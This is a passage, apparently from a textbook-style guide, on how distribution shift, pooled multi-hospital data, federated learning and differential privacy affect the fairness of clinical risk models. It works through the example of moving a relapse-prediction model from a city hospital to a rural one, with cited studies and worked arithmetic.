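| Base rates | Label shift | A bad flu season causes more relapses in group A | What relapsing patients look like, and what healthy ones look like |
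| How a condition shows itself | Concept shift | A new drug suppresses the fever that used to precede a relapse | Possibly everything else |
| How staff measure it | Measurement shift | The rural laboratory's machine reads 10% too high | The patients themselves |

*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) defines the first four kinds and notes that most real shifts combine several. The rural hospital could easily have all five.

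A demographic shift changes averages even if the model works as before within each group. In the original test, the model correctly classified 94% of group A and 54% of group B. If group B grew from a tenth of the patients to half, overall accuracy would fall from 90% to 74%.

Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse because either can give a hospital sicker patients, but they affect different properties of a model. To illustrate covariate shift, suppose every patient has a relapse risk of either 30% or 10%, the model predicts each patient's risk correctly, and the service selects everyone above 20%. At the city hospital, half of 1,000 patients have the higher risk. That half has 150 relapses and the other half has 50, so the service selects 75% of the patients who relapse. At a second hospital, only a fifth of 1,000 patients have the higher risk, and the service selects 60 of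 the 140 who relapse, or 43%. Every score is still correct, but the true positive rate is 32 points lower. If the patient mix differed in this way for only one of two groups, a model with equal true positive rates at the city hospital would have unequal rates at the second.

Under label shift, the true positive rate survives and the scores become wrong.

### When only base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out what label shift does to fairness when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. They start from an identity:

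share selected = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose both groups have a base rate of 30%, and the model has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1 in each. The model selects 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% of each group. Then the base rate in group A rises to 50%.

| | Group B | Group A, before | Group A, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
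| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Selected | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 77% | 89% |

Equalized odds still holds, because neither group's true or false positive rate has changed. Demographic parity and predictive parity both fail, even though the model is the same. Asiaee and Aryan also prove that demographic parity can still hold after base rates change only if the model is no better than chance or the changes offset each other exactly. In this example, both base rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points.

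That makes equalized odds attractive for a model that will travel, but it doesn't mean that the service can leave the model alone. Out of every 1,000 patients in group A, the model now misses 100 relapses instead of 60, and the program needs 450 places instead of 310. The scores are also too low. Asiaee and Aryan give the correction, which multiplies each patient's odds by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

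For group A, the factor is (0.5/0.5) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 2.3. If the old scores were calibrated, a patient who used to score 10% now has a risk of about 21%, which is above the service's 20% threshold. Correcting the scores to restore calibration therefore selects more people in group A. This raises the group's true and false positive rates, so equalized odds no longer holds.

All of this assumes that, within each group, the mix of features among patients who relapse is the same as before, and so is the mix among patients who stay well. This is plausible if more people catch the same illness, but it fails if the extra relapses have a new cause.

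Suppose the 200 extra relapses per 1,000 patients in group A come from an infection that leaves few signs at discharge, and the model detects only 30% of them. It then detects 240 of the 300 ordinary relapses and 60 of the new ones, so its true positive rate in group A falls from 80% to 60%, and equalized odds fails too. A covariate shift like the one above also violates the assumption, because it changes the mix of mild and severe cases among patients who relapse.

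Asiaee and Aryan tested their results mainly on artificial data, and on census data that they resampled to satisfy the assumption. The tests confirm the algebra, but they can't show how often the assumption holds in hospitals.

### Chest X-ray models at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran a large test without assuming any particular shift. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, including worst-group training. The four tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting a collapsed lung, and recognizing an image with no abnormal finding. They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed illness. They compared groups by age, race, sex, and race and sex together, which gave 16 pairs of a task and an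 attribute. They then tested the models on images from five other collections, three American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese.

In all 16 pairs, models that performed well in Boston also tended to perform well elsewhere. Fairness carried over far less reliably. In five pairs, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere (a negative correlation), and in three more the correlation was positive but only weak, below 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.50 for a collapsed lung by race and sex to 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age.

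Fairness carried over reasonably well in half the pairs, so choosing a fair model on home data has some value. But a developer who has only home data can't tell whether fairness will carry over in their case. The evidence on race is also limited, because only the Boston collection and one from Stanford recorded it. The eight pairs that involve race therefore amount to a test of one move between two American hospitals.

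Moving a model to a different population can open a gap between groups. A model trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no abnormal finding called sick men and sick women healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate was 0.8 percentage points higher for men and 3.9 points higher for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Measuring only overall performance would have shown a modest decline, but not that most of it was among women.

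Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a model when only home data are available, testing them across 42 combinations of new collection, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose internal features revealed least about patients' age, race or sex gave smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. To measure how much the features revealed, they froze each model's features and trained a second, simple model to guess the attribute from them. The best training method was one that deliberately removes such information.

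The likely explanation is that models use demographic traits as shortcuts. If older patients in Boston have enlarged hearts more often, a model can gain accuracy by recognizing age, but the link between age and enlarged hearts may be weaker or stronger in Hanoi. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched and warped the training images, which made demographic traits harder to detect. Consistent with this explanation, differences in error rate shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes.

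More recent work suggests that this explanation is too simple. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting one large pretrained model to particular diagnoses. The model's early layers contained the least information about race, yet predictions based on them had the largest gaps between groups. Across other combinations of layers, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues found no consistent relationship between demographic information and fairness. They concluded that developers have to test fairness directly for each task.

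The two studies can both be right. Gupta and colleagues compared ways of adapting a single model, while Yang and colleagues compared thousands of models at new hospitals. Yang and colleagues had also noted that a model can contain demographic information without using it. The health service could reasonably use low demographic information as a tiebreaker between two models that perform equally well in the city, but this doesn't replace testing on rural patients.

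### Income predictions across American states

Census data allow a cleaner comparison because respondents everywhere answer the same survey questions, which largely rules out measurement shift. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of about 1.66 million Americans for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained models on one state and tested them on the 49 others. Both accuracy and the gap in selection rates between racial groups varied widely from state to state, in either direction. Even a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in the state where it was trained could violate it in another.

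The effect of a fairness method also depended on the state. One method, which transforms the data before training, reduced the gap by about ten points in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting each group's threshold lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A published figure for a method's loss of accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the loss in a new place.

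Time mattered less than geography. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. These were four fairly calm years in one country, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a pandemic or a recession. Although a steady gap is easier to plan for, this one stayed large, so the model remained unfair.

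Ding and colleagues then compared one national model with a separate model for each state, adjusting both for demographic parity. The national model was 79.2% accurate and the state models 80.2%, and the gap between white and Black people was less than one point either way. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, seem to find the opposite. They measured gaps in error rates, as equalized odds does, and found the national model fairer than the typical state model.

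The two studies differ in where they applied the state models. Ding and colleagues used each model in its own state, while Ghodsi and colleagues tested it in the other states and compared it with a national model also trained without data from the destination state. Together, the results suggest that a model built for a place works best there, and that for a place without a model, data from many places are a safer starting point than data from one. If the rural hospital has too few records for its own model, the service should prefer a model trained at many hospitals to one trained only in the city.

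Correcting the state models for fairness in their own states reduced their gaps in other states, but the national model still had smaller gaps. Even the national model was much less fair to Black residents in some states, such as Montana and Iowa. Some small gaps were misleading. For example, the model trained in Puerto Rico, where only 12% of people earned more than $50,000, had a small gap in false negative rates elsewhere because it predicted a low income for nearly everyone.

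Ghodsi and colleagues also asked whether similarity between states could predict how well a model would transfer. They compared each state's average features and share of high earners with those of the country. The national model was generally fairer in states that resembled the country on both, but the pattern was loose. North Carolina, the most typical state when measured by its total distance from all the others, had an equalized-odds gap of 0.35, while Massachusetts, the least typical, had a gap of 0.30. Similarity can help the service guess which hospital will be hardest to serve, but the model still needs testing at hospitals that seem to be a good match.

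### Guarantees over a range of populations

If nobody knows exactly which population a model will be used on, one option is to make it fair across all the plausible ones. Recent methods do this for different kinds of shift, and each involves a trade-off.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, deal with changes in the mix of groups. They treat a model as fair if its overall behavior stays the same as the mix changes. If r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> are the selection rates in the two groups and π is group B's share of the patients, the overall selection rate is

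r<sub>A</sub> + π(r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>)

The overall rate is the same for every π only if r<sub>A</sub> = r<sub>B</sub>, which is demographic parity. Its slope as a function of π is the gap between the two groups' rates. The same argument works for the true positive rate if π is instead group B's share of the patients who relapse.

Taturyan and colleagues' method goes further and keeps the overall selection rate near a chosen target. It reweights the training data to imitate many different mixes of groups, trains a model on each version, and blends the models. It chooses the blend that loses the least accuracy while keeping the rate close to the target across a range of mixes. They trained it on census data from California and tested it on 11 other states. In every state, its selection rate stayed closer to the target than the other methods' rates did, though it still varied somewhat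 because the states differ in more than their racial mix.

The loss of accuracy depended on the dataset and the fairness rule. On a standard income dataset, all the methods had accuracies within half a point of one another when the rule required equal true positive rates. Under demographic parity, the new method lost more accuracy than the others at the strictest settings.

For the follow-up program, a constant true positive rate is more useful than a constant selection rate. Group B relapses more often, so if it grows from a tenth of the patients to half, a perfect model's selection rate should rise from 23% to 35%. Holding it at 23% would mean missing relapses. The original model found 80% of relapses in group A and 20% in group B, or 67% overall. At a hospital where half the relapses were in group B, it would find 50%. A model with a constant true positive rate would avoid that drop.

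Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, consider changes in patients' features instead. They calculate the largest gap the model could have in any population that could result from shifting those features by up to a distance δ. They keep everyone's group and outcome fixed, so the calculation covers small changes in measurement or in how a condition presents, but not a change in base rates.

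In a simple version of their guarantee, where no patient moves further than δ, the gap can't exceed

measured gap + (share of patients within δ of the threshold) ÷ (share of patients in the smaller comparison group)

Suppose the service measures a three-point gap in true positive rates between groups A and B. Group A patients who relapse make up 18% of all patients, and group B patients who relapse make up 5%. If 1% of all patients are close enough to the threshold for a small change to alter their result, the gap could reach 3 + 1/0.05 = 23 points. If the relapsing patients in each group made up 20% of all patients, the limit would be eight points. The guarantee is weakest for small minorities, who may need it most, because in the worst case nearly all the borderline patients belong to them.

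Worst-case estimates are deliberately conservative. When Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 people from a credit dataset, the worst-case estimate was usually larger than the model's true gap. A service that required a low worst-case estimate would therefore reject some models that would have worked well. But the ordinary estimates from these samples varied so much that a low estimate was weak evidence of a low true gap.

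Choosing δ is also difficult, since few hospitals could say how far their patients' features might shift. The exception is a shift caused by differences in measurement: if the rural laboratory's machine reads up to 10% higher than the city's, the service knows roughly how large a change to allow for.

Asiaee and Aryan's method handles changes in base rates by estimating the new rate in each group, correcting the scores, and resetting the thresholds to restore demographic parity. On artificial data, it reduced the gap in selection rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0. However, accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%, and the equalized-odds gap (the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates) rose from 0.029 to about 0.15. That increase would make the method a poor choice for a service concerned mainly with missed relapses. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the scores reduced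 the selection gap almost as much, to 2.3 points.

None of these methods covers all five shifts, so a guarantee is of little use unless the health service knows which shift it faces.

### What to do before using the model

The service can compare the two hospitals with little effort and no outcome data. It can check the mix of groups, the average features and the share of missing entries at each, and ask the laboratory and the nurses how they take and record measurements. About 400 patients from each group are enough to estimate any share to within five percentage points. But without outcomes, the service can't always tell which kind of shift has occurred. If the rural hospital has more high scores, its patients may be older, in which case the scores are correct, or its base rate may be higher, in which case the scores are too low.

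The service therefore needs to test the model on local patients whose outcomes it knows. This is called external validation, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as important but often neglected. It starts with assembling a good dataset and ends with judging whether the model would be useful in the clinic. The service can use last year's rural records if the hospital recorded outcomes properly.

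Many such tests are too small. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulates 100 tests of a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will get worse in hospital. Each test has 100 patients, about 43 of whom have the outcome, and comes from a population where the model is perfectly calibrated. The calibration curves still vary widely, so a single test of that size could easily make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of heart complications in Kawasaki disease, calculated that it needed at least 330 patients, with 33 outcomes, at a new hospital where 9.7% of patients had the complication. It had 443 patients and found that the model overestimated risk there.

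Those 330 patients are for one test of the whole population, but a fairness test needs enough people in every group. With 33 relapses, a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Measuring a rate near the service's 70% minimum to within ten points takes about 80 relapses. That means roughly 160 patients from group B, where half relapse, and 400 from group A, where a fifth do.

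The repair depends on what the test finds. If a machine reads 10% too high, the service should convert the readings, because adjusting the scores wouldn't correct the cause. If the model ranks patients well but its scores are too high or too low, recalibration will fix the scores. The simplest form multiplies everyone's odds by one factor, which needs little more data than estimating a base rate. If the scores are right but the model finds too few relapses, the service can lower the threshold. It can use the same 80 or so relapses per group to choose the new threshold and other patients to check it. A single threshold for the whole rural hospital treats its patients alike, but a separate one for group B uses ethnicity, so it should pass the tests for using ethnicity.

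If the model ranks rural patients badly, neither repair will help, because the signs it relies on mean something different for those patients. The service should then retrain the model before using it at that hospital.

Hospitals often skip much of this. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models in use, found that only a third had been checked for calibration. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on developers' assessments.

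### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

After the model goes into use, the service should keep checking its performance for each group separately. This is harder than the original test because the service must wait a month to learn whether a patient relapsed within that time, and longer if the patient went to another hospital. The program also makes the model look less accurate when it succeeds, because a patient whose relapse was prevented by a home visit appears in the records as a wrong prediction.

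While it waits, the service can estimate base rates from the share of patients the model selects. Rearranging the identity from the start gives

base rate = (share selected − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If the model selects 45% of group A, and the old true and false positive rates (80% and 10%) still hold, the group's base rate is (0.45 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.1) = 50%. With 500 recent patients, this estimate is accurate to about six percentage points. Asiaee and Aryan's experiments also suggest about 500 patients per group as a reasonable minimum.

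The estimate is accurate only if its assumption holds. In the example of the unfamiliar infection, the model selects 35% of group A, so the formula gives a base rate of 36% when the true figure is 50%. The service would see only a small rise and would not notice that the model was failing seriously.

The patients the model didn't select can reveal this. They get no visits, so the program doesn't change their outcomes. The service can use its estimate of the base rate to calculate how many of them should relapse, then compare that number with how many have relapsed a month later.

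| Group A | Selected | Estimated base rate | Expected relapses among those passed over | Actual relapses among those passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 31% | 30% | 9% | 9% |
| More relapses of the usual kind | 45% | 50% | 18% | 18% |
| Relapses of a new kind | 35% | 36% | 11% | 31% |

If the expected and actual figures agree, the service can correct the scores and add places. If they differ as much as in the last row, it should stop trusting the old error rates and find out what the model is missing. Among 200 passed-over patients, it would expect 22 relapses and see about 62. A small group might take years to produce 200 such patients. Even 50 would probably be enough to reveal a failure this large, since about 15 would relapse instead of five or six, but probably not enough to reveal a smaller one.

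Nurses can shorten the wait by phoning a random sample of the patients who weren't selected a week after discharge, with extra calls to the smallest groups. The service should decide in advance which result would make it suspend the model for a group, and what those patients would get instead. It could let doctors decide who gets a visit, or visit everyone above a certain age. Both options are crude, but either could start the same day.

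## Combining data from different sources

A hospital with too few records can add records from other hospitals, but this works only if a recorded value means about the same thing at each hospital. The same diagnosis code, laboratory reading or sum of money can mean different things in two databases.

### When the same value means different things

The best-known example is the American care management algorithm, mentioned earlier, that was less likely to select Black patients even when they were sicker. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the algorithm's use of predicted medical costs for the coming year to score patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the program.

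The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and worse treatment by the health system.

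The researchers estimated how many Black patients the algorithm missed by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrollments from 17.7% to 46.5%. For every 1,000 places, 288 had gone to white patients who were healthier than Black patients left out.

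That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model could have known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models, none of which used race, and these give a more realistic estimate of what a better label can achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and nearly double that, 26.7%, when it predicted chronic illnesses. The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients by 84%.

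Admissions and diagnosis codes, like spending, depend partly on access to care. Before the health service pools records from its two hospitals, it should pick a measure that depends less on access, such as blood pressure on arrival. If rural patients have far fewer diagnosis codes than city patients with the same blood pressure, the codes don't mean the same thing at both hospitals.

Devices cause a subtler version of the problem. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, trained a model to find suspicious mammograms in a Canadian screening program, where nearly all the images are normal. They then added abnormal images from two public collections, one of digital images from China and one of scanned film. They prepared all the images in the same way, yet the probability that the model ranked a suspicious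 Canadian image above a normal one fell from 74% to 64% with either collection and to 62% with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images it detected fell from 66% to 53–55%.

Another model could tell which collection an image came from almost perfectly, so preparing all the images the same way had not removed traces such as film grain and each manufacturer's contrast settings. However, the experiment was close to a worst case because every added image was abnormal and every normal image was Canadian. The model could therefore classify the added images just by recognizing their origin. The result can't show how much of the damage came from the devices rather than from this lopsided mix.

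### When adding a hospital makes a model worse

A model can learn the same shortcut from ordinary hospital data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four large collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. For each label, they trained one model on images from a single hospital and another on images from two hospitals, then tested both models on patients from both hospitals. They judged each model by its lowest accuracy among four groups, the sick and the healthy at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though two of the four test groups came from that hospital.

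The likely reason is that diseases were much more common in some collections than in others. Fluid in the lung tissue, for example, appeared in 26% of the images in one collection and about 1% in another. A model trained on both can do well on average by recognizing the hospital and guessing based on how common the disease is there. It then misses sick patients where the disease is rare and raises false alarms where it is common. Of the 47 failures, 37 fit this pattern. Recognizing the hospital is easy. A neural network given only a patch of eight by eight pixels from the middle of an X-ray picked the right collection out of four 73% of the time.

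A model can be right to use the hospital as a predictor. Suppose a symptom doubles the odds of relapse. A patient with the symptom then has a 67% risk at a hospital where half of all patients relapse, and a 33% risk at one where a fifth do. A model is correct to give these two patients different scores if the difference in base rates is real and lasts. The different scores are wrong if one hospital merely records more of its relapses, and the association between hospital and relapse is useless at a third hospital. Some of the failures that Compton and colleagues found may therefore come from reasonable scores combined with a cutoff that suited only one of the hospitals.

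They also tried discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common in both sets. This improved the model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but it beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of those. Discarding images made the model worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it had less data to learn from.

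Adding training data from similar hospitals can improve a model. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. To measure how similar two hospitals were, they trained a classifier to identify which one a record came from, and counted the hospitals as more similar the harder this was. At one hospital, a model trained on local patients was given pairs of patients, one who died and one who survived, and 84.2% of the time it ranked the one who died as being at higher risk. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 85.5%, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 82.6%. Similarity in patients' age, sex and race did not predict how well a model would transfer between hospitals.

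At that hospital, however, adding the three most similar sources widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served patient groups from 20 to 45 percentage points. At another hospital, the same strategy narrowed the gap from 33 points to 5. Some groups were very small, so much of this could be chance, but better overall results don't guarantee better results for every group.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked at this more closely in the same database. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. They repeated this for every pair of hospitals, with and without recalibrating the scores afterward. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

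| | Black patients | White patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best added hospital | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Worst added hospital | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best, with recalibration | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Worst, with recalibration | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

Choosing the hospital with the most patients from a group, the highest share of them, or the patients most similar to them didn't reliably benefit that group. Tan and colleagues recommend choosing sources carefully and then recalibrating, but the table supports careful selection better than recalibration. Recalibration made the worst outcomes worse for every group except white patients, possibly because it fitted a single curve to 200 patients, most of whom were usually white.

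For minority groups, adding a source tended to help when it brought the model's predicted death rate for the group closer to the actual rate. This makes sense, but it saves the service little work, because checking it requires training a model with the new source and comparing its predictions with real outcomes. By then, the service could simply measure accuracy.

The service should therefore add one source at a time, test each version of the model on the service's own held-out patients, and drop any source that makes a measurable group clearly worse off. With good documentation, it can rule out some sources before training. Molamohammadi and colleagues recommend such documentation partly because instruments, sampling and instructions to annotators differ between sources.

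### Fairness that does not add up

Even if records mean the same thing at every hospital, a program can be fair at each hospital but unfair across the region. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B attend the city hospital, and the rest attend the rural one.

| | City hospital | Rural hospital | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% selected | 20% selected | 74% selected |
| Group B | 80% selected | 20% selected | 26% selected |

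The regional rate for group A is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and for group B it is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. Each hospital satisfies demographic parity, but across the region members of group A are almost three times as likely to get a visit as members of group B.

The reverse can also happen. If each group is split evenly between the hospitals, and the city selects only group A while the rural hospital selects only group B, both groups have a regional rate of 50%. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, use similar examples to separate three kinds of disparity:

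overall disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

Hamman and Dutta measure each kind of disparity in bits, as the amount of information a decision reveals about a person's group. Unique disparity appears both overall and within each hospital, as when both hospitals favor group A. Redundant disparity comes from the groups attending different hospitals, and masked disparity is favoritism that cancels out across hospitals. If the two groups are the same size, the overall disparity in the table is about 0.17 bits, all of it redundant. They prove that redundant disparity limits the overall fairness achievable by correcting each hospital separately.

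The follow-up program shows why. If each group has 1,000 people, each hospital has 1,000 patients, with 800 places in the city and 200 in the country. The service cannot equalize the groups' regional rates by favoring group B while leaving the places where they are. Even if every group B patient in the city got a place and every place in the country went to group B, group B would have 300 places and group A would have 700. Rural patients in group A would get nothing, and the regional gap would still be 40 points. Moving 300 places from the city to the country would give every patient in both groups a 50% chance.

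It therefore makes sense to judge each decision at the level where it is made. Rural doctors can't create places, so it is fair to judge them on whether they treat their own patients alike. The health service decides how many places each hospital gets, so the regional rates test that decision. Checking only the regional rates would be a mistake, because favoritism toward group B in rural areas doesn't help a group B patient turned away in the city.

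The regional gap is not necessarily unjust either. If few rural patients relapse, the service should instead compare true positive rates, the share of relapses the program finds in each group. But the same arithmetic applies to these rates. If the table showed true positive rates, the program would be missing 74% of relapses in group B and 26% in group A, and a difference in base rates could not justify that gap.

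### Training together without sharing records

Hospitals that can't share records can still train a model together. This is called federated learning, and the most common method is federated averaging:

1. A central server sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model further on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed model but keeps the records.
4. The server averages the models and sends out the result.
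5. The hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

The usual average weights each hospital by its number of records, so a large hospital dominates it. Suppose the model has only one adjustable number, the weight it gives to missed appointments, and the best value is 0 at the city hospital and 1 at the rural one. If the city hospital has 900 records and the rural hospital has 100, the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The error, measured as the squared distance from each hospital's best value, is 0.01 for the city hospital and 0.81 for the rural one. The server could weight the hospitals equally, but then each rural record, including any errors in it, would count nine times as much as a city record.

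Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019, minimizes the error under the worst possible mix of hospitals, so it doesn't assume that future patients will come from the hospitals in the same proportions as the records. If any mix is possible, this amounts to worst-group training with hospitals as the groups.

In q-fair federated learning, proposed by Li, Sanjabi and colleagues the same year, the developer chooses a point between the two. The method minimizes

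sum over hospitals of (share of records) × (error)<sup>q+1</sup> ÷ (q + 1)

With q = 0, this is the ordinary average. A higher q makes large errors count for more, and as q grows the result approaches the agnostic one.

| Method | Shared weight | City error | Rural error | Average error per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging (q = 0) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| q = 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
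| q = 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Like worst-group training, both methods can give too much influence to a hospital with bad records. The agnostic method can limit this by restricting the possible mixes. If the rural hospital's share can't exceed 30%, the shared weight is 0.3, and the errors are 0.09 and 0.49.

No single value fits both hospitals, so personalizing the model may work better. Each hospital starts from the shared model and adjusts it to its own patients, with a penalty for moving too far. If fitting local patients and staying near the shared value of 0.1 count equally, the city hospital ends up at 0.05 and the rural hospital at 0.55. The errors fall to 0.0025 and about 0.20, so both hospitals do better than with federated averaging. As with separate models for groups, a hospital with few records should stay closer to the shared model.

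### Fairness between hospitals and fairness between groups

Agnostic and q-fair learning compare participants, which here are hospitals. Neither method accounts for how performance within a hospital differs between groups A and B, so improving a hospital's average can widen the gap between the groups.

Suppose a city hospital and a rural hospital each have 100 patients who relapse, 80 from group A and 20 from group B. A model finds 80% of the relapses in each group at the city hospital and 60% in each group at the rural one, so its detection rate differs between hospitals but not between groups. Further training raises the rural hospital's rate because the model finds more relapses in group A, which is larger and easier to learn about.

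| Share of relapses found | City | Rural, before | Rural, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| Group B | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| All patients | 80% | 60% | 80% |

The model now finds the same share of relapses at each hospital, but across the region it finds 82.5% of those in group A and 70% of those in group B. Group B got none of the benefit, though this isn't leveling down, because nobody is worse off. If the service then used better records in the city to find every group B relapse there, group B's regional rate would rise to 80%, but the city's overall rate would be 84%, so the gap between hospitals would reopen.

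The service could avoid some of this by treating each combination of group and hospital as a separate group. It would then need data on enough relapses in each combination, and the hospitals would have to send the server separate results for each group. Hamman and Dutta note that many methods for overall fairness need this kind of extra information.

Recent methods try to control fairness both within hospitals and across the whole network. *LoGoFair* (2025) explains that when participants' data differ, neither kind of fairness implies the other, so a method designed for one may not achieve the other. *FedFACT* (2025) likewise measures gaps at both levels.

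Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, calculate how much accuracy a model loses when it must be fair both at each hospital and across the whole network. They train a model by federated averaging, then adjust how each hospital turns scores into decisions for each group. The adjustment loses as little accuracy as possible while keeping the gap in true positive rates between groups below one limit at each hospital and another across the network. In their experiments, it lost less accuracy than earlier methods at a comparable level of fairness, and used 20% less communication and 33% less computation.

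A developer can set each limit separately, which is useful when the regional gap matters more than the local ones. But the decisions depend on a patient's group, so the health service should apply its tests for using ethnicity. Changing the decisions also cannot create more places at the rural hospital.

### Privacy noise and small groups

Federated learning keeps records in each hospital, but a model updated on those records can still reveal something about the patients, especially if there are few of them. The standard protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no result depends much on any one person. Formally, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε means more privacy but also more noise.

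Suppose each hospital reports how many patients in a group relapsed. One person changes the count by at most one, so the noise needed is the same for a group of 20 as for a group of 900. With the common Laplace method and a strict ε of 0.1, the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 14 patients. The table compares the error this noise adds to a group's estimated base rate with ordinary sampling error, assuming a true rate of 30%.

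| Patients in the group | Typical sampling error | Typical error from privacy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 14 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 71 points |

Cutting a group to a quarter of its size doubles its sampling error but quadruples its privacy error. With ε = 1, the privacy errors are a tenth as large, so they would hardly matter for the group of 100 but would still be seven points for the group of 20.

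Another problem with private training is that, before adding noise, it limits how far any one patient can move the model. This mostly affects patients whose risk the model gets badly wrong. Suppose 900 patients in group A each pull a score down by 0.2, and 100 in group B each pull it up by 2. Together they move it up by 200 − 180 = 20. If each patient's pull is limited to 1, group B's total pull falls to 100 and the score moves down by 80, away from what group B needs.

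Experiments support this reasoning. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that private training reduced neural networks' accuracy much more for underrepresented groups. For example, it widened the accuracy gap between Black and white faces in a gender classifier.

The health service can't protect small groups less, because their members are often the easiest to identify. It can, however, add less noise for the same protection. Suppose ten hospitals each have 20 patients from a small group. If each hospital adds its own noise to its count, the combined error is about 45 patients, or 22 percentage points in the group's base rate. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the total, each hospital can add a smaller share of the noise, which reduces the error to about 14 patients, or 7 points.

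The service can also raise the limit on each patient's influence. In the example, a limit of 2 would restore the correct direction but require twice as much noise as a limit of 1, so this helps only if there are enough patients to keep the noise relatively small. Querying the data less often also helps, since each additional report or round of training weakens the privacy guarantee.

Personalization can recover some of the lost accuracy. The hospitals can train the shared model with noise, and each can then adjust its own copy without noise, as long as that copy and its detailed results never leave the hospital. Before adopting a private model, each hospital should also use the same held-out patients to compare it, group by group, with a version trained without noise.

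## Deciding whether to import, adapt or build a system locally

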